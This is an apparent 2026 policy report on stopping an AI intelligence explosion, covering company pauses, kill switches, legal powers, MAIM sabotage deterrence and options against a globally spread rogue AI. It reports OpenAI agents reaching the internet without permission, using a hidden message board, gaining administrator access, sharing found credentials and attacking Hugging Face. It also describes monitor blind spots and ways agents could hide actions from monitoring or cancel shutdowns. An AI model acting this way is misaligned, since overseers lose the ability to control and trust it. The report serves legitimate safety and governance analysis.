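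The dispute over chips makes cooperation harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will need its help to count chips they could once have traced through foreign suppliers.

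The two governments run their AI dialogue through their trade talks, so a quarrel over chips or minerals could interrupt the talks on AI safety even if both still wanted them to continue. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

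## Ordering and carrying out an emergency stop

The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but they haven't agreed on how to stop one. If automated research started to run away now, the company itself would probably be the first to try to halt it. Someone would have to detect the problem, decide it justified a halt and give the order. Engineers would then have to shut the systems down and confirm that nothing was still running. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work for safety reasons in 2026, which gives some idea of how long these steps take.

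### The July shutdown

OpenAI had its first warning long before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Their staff fixed that problem and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

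| Step | Who acted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI staff, then its security monitoring | Early signs in late May; decisive alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began |
| Decision and order | OpenAI | 19 July |
| Execution | OpenAI | Began stopping the test runs on 19 July; shut down the software environment used for training on 20 July |
| Confirmation | OpenAI | Linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July; still reviewing its agents' past activity in late October |

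OpenAI acted within about a day of understanding that something was wrong, but it took much longer to reach that understanding. Late in the accelerating example of an intelligence explosion, software quality doubles every 12 days. At that pace, it would improve about 1.6-fold in the eight days between the start of the attack and the alert, and more than 20-fold in the seven or eight weeks between the first signs and the alert. A doubling time of 12 days may well be too short, but a company that takes weeks to connect its own warnings would also struggle with a much slower explosion.

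OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the behaviour looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because it calls for a pause when staff are unsure. An hour's delay would matter very little even with 12-day doublings.

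The weak point of an emergency stop is that monitors can miss the behaviour that should trigger it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's claim that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI used lessons from that incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the claim is little evidence of how they would handle something new. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitor ten times each. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. OpenAI estimates that thorough monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

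These systems look for misconduct such as data theft, so they might not react to well-behaved agents that were making research ten times faster. To stop such a speedup, someone would have to notice it and persuade managers that it was dangerous, and no company has published a procedure for doing that within an hour.

### What the pauses stopped

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause, and neither paused all of its research. Two of the pauses covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Anthropic's covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset.

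| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | End of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 19 July | Hacking tests, then frontier models' work in research clusters if it involved running code or tools with internet access | Other research | Job by job; many involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | After two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold |
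| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and product releases | January at the earliest |

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Of these pauses, only Anthropic's was still in force in early December.

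OpenAI's September pause would have been the most useful against a runaway feedback loop. After finding that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. If a company pauses only training, its AI models can keep doing research. They could use the pause to design better methods, which the company could then apply all at once when training restarted.

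During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, so the pause did some good, but this doesn't show that the environments are now secure. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

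Anthropic's pause is more of a delay than an emergency stop. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects will make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

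Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That's a good reason to believe the delay is real, but it doesn't show how much research continued during the delay.

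### Ways to switch off the machines

A developer can usually stop its own systems more precisely than anyone else can, because it knows what each job is doing, but it may also be the least willing to do so. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. An AI with such access could in principle cancel a shutdown command or restart a job that engineers had ended.

Companies can already buy products for stopping ordinary agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account. According to Axios, it also blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. This should work well when an agent has only the credentials its owner gave it, but the agents in July found other credentials on the internet and shared them.

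If the developer refused to stop, the data centre's operator could suspend its jobs. Chan and colleagues propose preparing for this in advance. Preparation matters because an operator may not know what its customers are computing, and without a list of the relevant jobs it might stop the wrong ones or have to shut down the whole site. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside operator to suspend its jobs, and one that rents from several operators could move the work between them before they had all received the order. Operators would also need a quick way to authenticate an order, or an impostor could use the procedure to shut down a competitor.

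Cutting a data centre's network connection could keep an AI from escaping, but it wouldn't end a feedback loop inside the building, which may not need the internet. Cutting the power would end it, but large data centres have batteries and generators for when the grid fails, so someone would have to turn those off too. Every other customer at the site would lose service, and the model weights would still be in storage when the power came back.

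Protection against escape can also slow an emergency stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical US government project whose data centres have no outside network connection. The president could order an immediate halt, but a designated person inside the project would have to carry it out because nobody could do so remotely. The plan would fail if that person was unreachable or refused.

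Chips with renewable licences would avoid this problem because they stop working unless their licences are renewed. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed such a chip in 2024. The licence period would determine how fast the stop worked. If licences lasted 30 days, a developer that had just renewed could continue for a month, enough time for software quality to rise more than fivefold if it doubled every 12 days. With daily licences, software quality would rise by 6% at most. But a fault at the licensing office that lasted more than a day could then shut down every licensed chip in the world, including those running hospitals' software.

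Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties share control of the licences. Suppose the US, China and a neutral body each hold a key. If all three must approve a renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down, but if one approval is enough, any one of them can keep the chips running during an emergency. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise, though two parties could still combine against the third. None of these rules would affect the millions of chips already in use without the licensing feature, and someone who stole enough keys could keep renewing licences for a forbidden project.

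Plan A goes further and would let a rival state disable a country's new chips. If the agreement collapsed, the US and China might have ten or a hundred times as much compute to race with as when they signed it. To prevent this, each country could hold a kill switch for the chips the other had added since the deal. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the US and Canada for China, so that the other could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory.

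Giving each side a switch that can turn off the other's new chips makes sense as a way of removing the extra compute if the agreement fails. It's a poor emergency stop for a single runaway project, because the switch would affect far more than that project and a hostile government would control it. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and AI does most of the country's work. Switching off the new chips would wreck the economy, so a leader might hesitate to do it even in an emergency. A less scrupulous leader could use the threat for extortion. In a crisis, each side might also rush to use its switch before the other did, and a hacker or a rogue AI that gained control of a switch could do the same damage.

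### Who has the legal power to stop a training run

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

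These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The Commission could make a company withdraw its chatbot from Europe, but the company could still train a successor in the US. The Commission might argue that pausing the training was necessary to reduce risk, but the Act doesn't expressly let it order a pause, and a company would probably challenge the order in court.

American law is no clearer. California and New York enforce their reporting laws with fines, of up to $1 million per violation in California, but neither law expressly lets state officials halt a training run. No federal law requires a licence to train a model. The closest thing to an emergency power may be the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. A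 president might use it to reserve so many chips for a government project that no private company could do a frontier training run. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. It would also stop everyone except the project the president preferred, which is the kind of abuse that a stopping power should prevent.

A government can send police to a data centre on its own territory and argue about the law afterwards. China's government could probably act faster than America's because it has more direct control over companies. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a related criticism of Plan A, which relies on independent evaluators to make up for governments' lack of expertise. The evaluators might correctly identify a dangerous project, but officials would still need the legal authority to stop it and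 a procedure for hearing the company's side.

Amodei wants Congress to give regulators the authority to block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under the law he proposed on 30 November, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, but he didn't suggest any values.

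His proposal also includes a waiting period that could slow a feedback loop without anyone having to detect an emergency. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. The wait would set a minimum generation time, which Ord considers important to how fast an explosion could go. If it were 90 days, a developer could start using new models for this research only about four times a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would still allow about 26 rounds a year.

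A developer could get around a waiting period by releasing many small improvements internally, none of them "much more capable" than the last. It could also describe capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself under its own rule. Existing models could also continue doing research during the waiting period. A legal waiting period would still probably be more reliable than an emergency order, because officials wouldn't have to win an argument with the company while the process was accelerating.

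### Emergency plans and who they favour

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", meaning all the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand. They favour an eventual worldwide halt, but note that people who don't could still want the ability to stop in an emergency. They list how to design a suitable emergency plan as an open research question. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still urging governments to write such plans and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

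Hastings-Woodhouse gives an unusually specific procedure, written for the hypothetical government project:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run through a single designated contact. That person has no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within an hour, the staff member sends a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams.
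3. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing would be acceptably safe.

Toyota gives its production workers similar authority to stop the line when they see a fault. An AI project would have more reason to worry about sabotage, since a disloyal employee could use false alarms to delay it. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. But it would also let a manager in a hurry overrule a junior employee who was right, so the board needs members who don't benefit from faster progress.

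Governments can already send urgent warnings quickly. The US set up the CRITIC system in 1959 to send the president intelligence about imminent threats, and within a year it had cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department now practises sending such messages in under ten minutes. Deciding how to respond to a message about AI would take longer. A president who had never seen a plan for an emergency stop would first need someone to explain what a training run was and who could stop it.

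A government that can stop a developer can also choose which company wins. It could do so without openly favouring anyone, by investigating one company's warning signs in a day and another's in two months. When Amodei called in June for government authority to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wrongful six-week halt could therefore erase much of the top company's lead, even if a court later ruled in its favour.

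Some protections are fairly simple. The law could set the same thresholds for every developer, make each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, and require officials to publish their reasons once the emergency was over. Government projects should have to obey the same orders, or a president could stop every private competitor while the government's own projects continued.

A fair order against one company could still fail to contain the explosion. Suppose software quality was doubling every 12 days at two companies and a government stopped only one of them for six weeks. The other company's software would improve about 11-fold. Officials would have to be ready to pause every developer close to the frontier at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. They could order this only within their own country, and a rival abroad might treat the pause as a chance to get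 ahead.

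## Deterring a runaway project by threat of sabotage

A government could threaten to sabotage AI research at a foreign company that it can't order to stop. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it.

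### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's intelligence explosion threatens a state's survival however it turns out. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become far more powerful than any other country. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that automated scientists might quickly design weapons that make nuclear arsenals useless. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't help much, since Russia, for example, would be unlikely to stake its survival on an American promise.

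The threatened state would begin by spying on the project. If it saw a danger, it could secretly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks, then strike data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down and lets the threatened state find out whether milder measures are enough.

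*Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that this standoff already exists by default, because AI powers have the motive and the means to sabotage each other. There is little evidence for this. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI companies and prepare cyberattacks. But MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody could see any threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the US research organisation RAND, judged that neither the US nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms.

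Secret sabotage may be happening, but it can't deter people who don't know about the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it. Attitudes may be changing. In autumn 2026, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter article. Warning of those risks still falls far short of threatening to attack the companies that build the AI.

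### MAIM as a simple game

Suppose a leading state chooses whether to race, which means letting automated research run as fast as it can. A rival then chooses whether to sabotage the project. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Leader races, rival waits | 10 | −10 |
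| Leader races, rival sabotages the project | −4 | −3 |

If the leader races, the rival does better by attacking (−3) than by waiting (−10). The leader can predict this, so it holds back and gets 0 instead of −4. Neither side attacks, which is what MAIM is meant to achieve.

This reasoning assumes that the rival always notices the project and always succeeds in disrupting it. If the chance of both is q, and failed sabotage costs the leader nothing, racing is worth

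−4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 14q

Racing is therefore the better choice unless q is above about 71%. A rival with an 80% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of disrupting it would have a q of 64%, so deterrence would fail. If the leader valued victory at 100 instead of 10, q would have to exceed 96%. MIRI makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that the more a state believes superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, the harder it is to deter.

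Mistaken attacks weaken deterrence too. If the rival had a 50% chance of attacking a leader that was holding back, restraint would be worth −2 instead of 0, and q would have to exceed 86%.

The rival also has to consider the risk that sabotage starts a war. Suppose sabotage always works, but the rival would lose 100 in a war. It would then do better to wait if the chance of war were above about 7%. But if it expected a loss of 50 from the leader's victory, it would accept a chance of almost 50%. Fear of the leader's victory makes MAIM's threat believable, but it also makes a state more willing to risk war.

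A forum critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, says MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. But the simple game does have a peaceful equilibrium if q is high enough and the probability of war is low enough. Governments would have to guess both numbers, and their guesses could easily differ.

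MAIM is stable only if a rival can see a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from an ordinary one, disrupt it, and expect retaliation to stay limited. Barnett and Scher emphasise visibility and the ability to sabotage, and think states could deliberately increase both.

### Seeing a software-driven explosion

A software-driven explosion would be especially hard for foreign spies to detect because it needs no new data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. METR needed eleven weeks to judge Anthropic's pace even with the company's cooperation, which a foreign agency would not have.

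Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to respond. The earlier worked example supports them on timing, since the tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months. But for most of the first year, a foreign agency might have too little evidence to convince its own government, let alone justify an attack.

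Hendrycks and Khoja also count on poor security at AI companies, which leaves their secrets open to well-equipped states. That access may not last, because better protection against thieves and escaping AI also keeps out foreign spies. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney therefore suggests that governments that prefer MAIM to a race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch projects and sabotage them without bombing them. This would also make the model weights easier to steal, which is a serious risk to take to reassure a rival.

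### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion", as the red line that provokes sabotage. They say an attack would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without people.

Companies are approaching that point gradually, and a rival would struggle to explain why it tolerated AI leading 90% of a company's research but treated 95% as a reason for war. A state could take many small steps, none large enough to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI adds that a model built to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research as well, so a company could approach that point without intending to.

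*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests threatening sabotage to obtain inspections, which would make the line easier to monitor. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat isn't credible until the state can monitor the line, and it can't do that without the inspections. The only alternative MIRI sees is to threaten something else, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, which amounts to blackmail.

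Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Ambiguity probably helps there. But a company could cross the line to autonomous research without any visible event, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

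### Whether sabotage would work

Frontier data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Recent attacks support part of this argument by showing that drones can put commercial data centres out of action. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. RUSI attributes this damage to debris from a nearby strike, while Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) relays a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that Iran targeted the site deliberately. Fortune describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data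 centres in a conflict. However, they took place near Iran during a war, and Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project.

Stopping a superpower's AI research would be much harder. Mazarr and two colleagues argued in an earlier RAND critique that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less drastic but also less thorough. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run was sabotaged could go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

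MIRI also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in a crisis. In these games, the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but MIRI had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development. Games are weak evidence about a real conflict, but they suggest that sabotage would slow a rival rather than stop it. That may not be enough to deter a government that thinks it could win permanently.

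### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Sabotage aimed only at an AI project could also harm banks, hospitals or the armed forces if they use the same data centre. The Iranian strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, and Fortune reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud. Delaney therefore suggests building AI data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, if governments want sabotage to be less dangerous.

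A missile strike on a data centre could also be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch a long-range strike on the US that Americans would know was non-nuclear. An American president might have minutes to decide whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. But the target might see it as an unprovoked attack on its leading industry. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Even if neither wants to crash, each gains by seeming willing to. An existing crisis would make the standoff more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that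 an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun there.

Backing down might also be difficult. The US government would have to halt private companies, and its legal power to do so is uncertain.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Under both MAIM and nuclear deterrence, each side stays vulnerable to the other and expects an attempt to dominate to provoke a ruinous response. The two differ in when that response comes and what keeps the standoff stable.

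| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the threatened attack comes | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival finishes its AI |
| What triggers it | A nuclear strike, which is obvious | A judgement about secret research |
| What the target loses | Its cities and perhaps its existence | Its AI project, unless the conflict spreads |
| Effect of hiding and hardening | Protects the ability to retaliate, which adds stability | Protects the project from sabotage, which removes the deterrent |

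Mazarr argues that MAIM, by making striking first the policy, reverses the Cold War logic that peace depends on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. Let V be the value of winning by a nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. A first strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than

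(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify a first strike when π is 50%, and more than 100,000 when π is 1%. An arsenal that can survive attack therefore makes a first strike irrational for almost any prize. In the paper's model of the AI race, by contrast, the expected damage from a disaster does not affect the decision to go ahead, because a state that waits is equally exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

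Sabotage could be the missing penalty, since a state could avoid it by holding back. But RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the simple game, this would raise the leader's payoff from being sabotaged from −4 to 0, so racing would be worth trying whenever it had any chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on defences and might choose less provocative methods. That would slow the project, which is a weaker result than deterrence.

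Hendrycks and Khoja also say critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM could match the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on prevention, so it doesn't need retaliation or even proof of who carried out an attack. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts are closer in method, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the US and China both have them.

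### Revisions and alternatives

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025 presents MAIM as a temporary arrangement, which they hope will hold for some years until states can move to a more stable system with inspections. They accept that the red line may have to be drawn earlier if autonomous research proves too close to superintelligence. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* extends the idea beyond two superpowers, giving a role in deterrence to every participating country and to an international body that controls compute.

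MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Spies can see factories and buildings far more easily than research methods, and an attack at that stage would leave more room for error. But large data centres already exist, so this line would now require states to dismantle or restrict them, and it would delay AI's benefits.

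Mazarr prefers to remove the reasons for attack. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the US and China would watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, protect their societies against AI accidents and misuse, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly favours resilience over limits on the pace of AI. These plans would probably carry less risk of war than MAIM, but they wouldn't stop an explosion. Mazarr even recommends dispersing and hardening AI sites, which would make a runaway project harder to shut down from outside. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so that no one gains a sudden advantage. If automated research compressed those steps into a few months, his plan would offer much less protection.

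Promises are also hard to trust, because a state that planned domination would have every reason to make the same ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to show it won't abuse a decisive advantage, while its rival decides whether to attack before that advantage arrives. Delaney suggests designing the AI itself to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the rival would need some way to check this. The aim would be to convince the rival that it faced only what *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls a "safe loss", in which it would lose the race but remain safe.

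### How much delay, and at what risk

Delaney guesses that there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. One commenter on the review guesses about 60% if mild sabotage counts, but thinks direct strikes are unlikely.

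Destroying chips would leave the developer's algorithms intact, along with any models stored elsewhere. If an attack destroyed half of a project's chips, one doubling of software efficiency would make up for the loss. That takes 4.5 months at the start of the worked example. Making up for the loss of 90% would take about 15 months. Once software efficiency doubled every 12 days, the same recoveries would take 12 days and about 40 days. The real delays would be longer if the shortage of chips slowed research, or shorter if the developer could find replacements. Either way, sabotage would delay a project most if it came before an explosion had gone far, when the evidence for attacking is weakest.

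The threat would also weaken as better algorithms made projects easier to hide. The same commenter expects low-level sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most, after which development would speed up again, probably in secret.

Over those years, the risk of war could add up. If MAIM led to ten crises, each with an independent 5% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40%. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an unrestrained race would cause crises too, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that the risk of escalation rises in both cases. Nobody has reliably estimated which risk is greater. Without inspections, governments that threaten sabotage would have to risk war based on a guess about a company's research. The threat is easiest to defend as a way to enforce an agreement with inspections, because both sides would then know what was forbidden and have better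 evidence of a violation.

Deterrence also requires someone who can give in to the threat. A government that had lost control of its AI could no longer call off the project, however much it feared an attack, and the AI might not care what happened to the country that built it.

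## Last-resort action against an AI that has spread worldwide

To stop a rogue AI with copies running in dozens of countries, a government would have to act against machines with thousands of owners, many of them unknown. Some of those machines would also be doing essential work for people.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three ways to counter an AI that has spread worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent against the rogue one. Vermeer chose these options because they might reach the whole world and the US might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

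The paper covers only the extreme case of an AI that can survive without human maintenance and threatens an imminent catastrophe. No known system could keep running without people to operate its power stations and replace its chips.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The aim of setting one off would be to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or the grid that powers them.

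The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin a small electronic component attached to it. But buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up only about 50 volts. Large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, so the pulse could leave the machines most useful to the AI intact while damaging the grid that people depend on. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

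Each explosion would produce a near-maximum pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland US and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and how long is unknown.

The attack would also destroy computers, communications and electricity that people needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, it could end up stronger relative to humanity than before. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

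Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and his reasons are convincing. An attack on a few known data centres would need far fewer warheads, but a government that knew where they were could usually cut their power instead. An attack wide enough to reach machines in unknown locations would do the most harm and be the most likely to start a nuclear war.

### Shutting down the internet

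The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies, but a shutdown wouldn't remove those copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that governments could target.

| Target | What a shutdown would require | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell each other where to send data | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
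| The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them based in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

The domain name system looks like the easiest target for the US to shut down, because the only three operators outside the US are in friendly countries: Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Stored copies of the system's records would keep most websites reachable for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but a program could keep its own list of numerical addresses. Shutting down the system might therefore harm people much more than the AI.

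Physically disconnecting the whole internet would take too long to be useful. But a few places carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, and Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

Slowing network connections could greatly delay copying without stopping coordination. Suppose the model's weights take up one terabyte. Copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but three months at one megabit per second. A short message would still arrive almost immediately at the slower speed, so copies already running could continue to work together.

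Banks, emergency services, traffic systems, industrial plants and armed forces all depend on the internet, so even a partial shutdown could cost lives if it lasted. The people removing the AI would also have to coordinate their work without the internet. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing and domain names might be feasible, at least temporarily, but only if the US could take control of the necessary organisations and the AI couldn't find another way to communicate, though a very capable AI probably could.

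### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option has two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing capacity, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Both would have to break into other people's machines and stay there. Vermin could slow a hospital's computers as easily as the rogue AI's. Ideally, they would have a built-in off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

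The hunter's main problem is that it might have to be as independent as its target to beat it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Its important advantage would be computing power, which a rogue AI has to steal or buy, while governments could give the hunter whole data centres. If more compute makes an AI more capable, the hunter might win even with restrictions on its behaviour. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. They would also be no help in a crisis that began before anyone had built and tested them.

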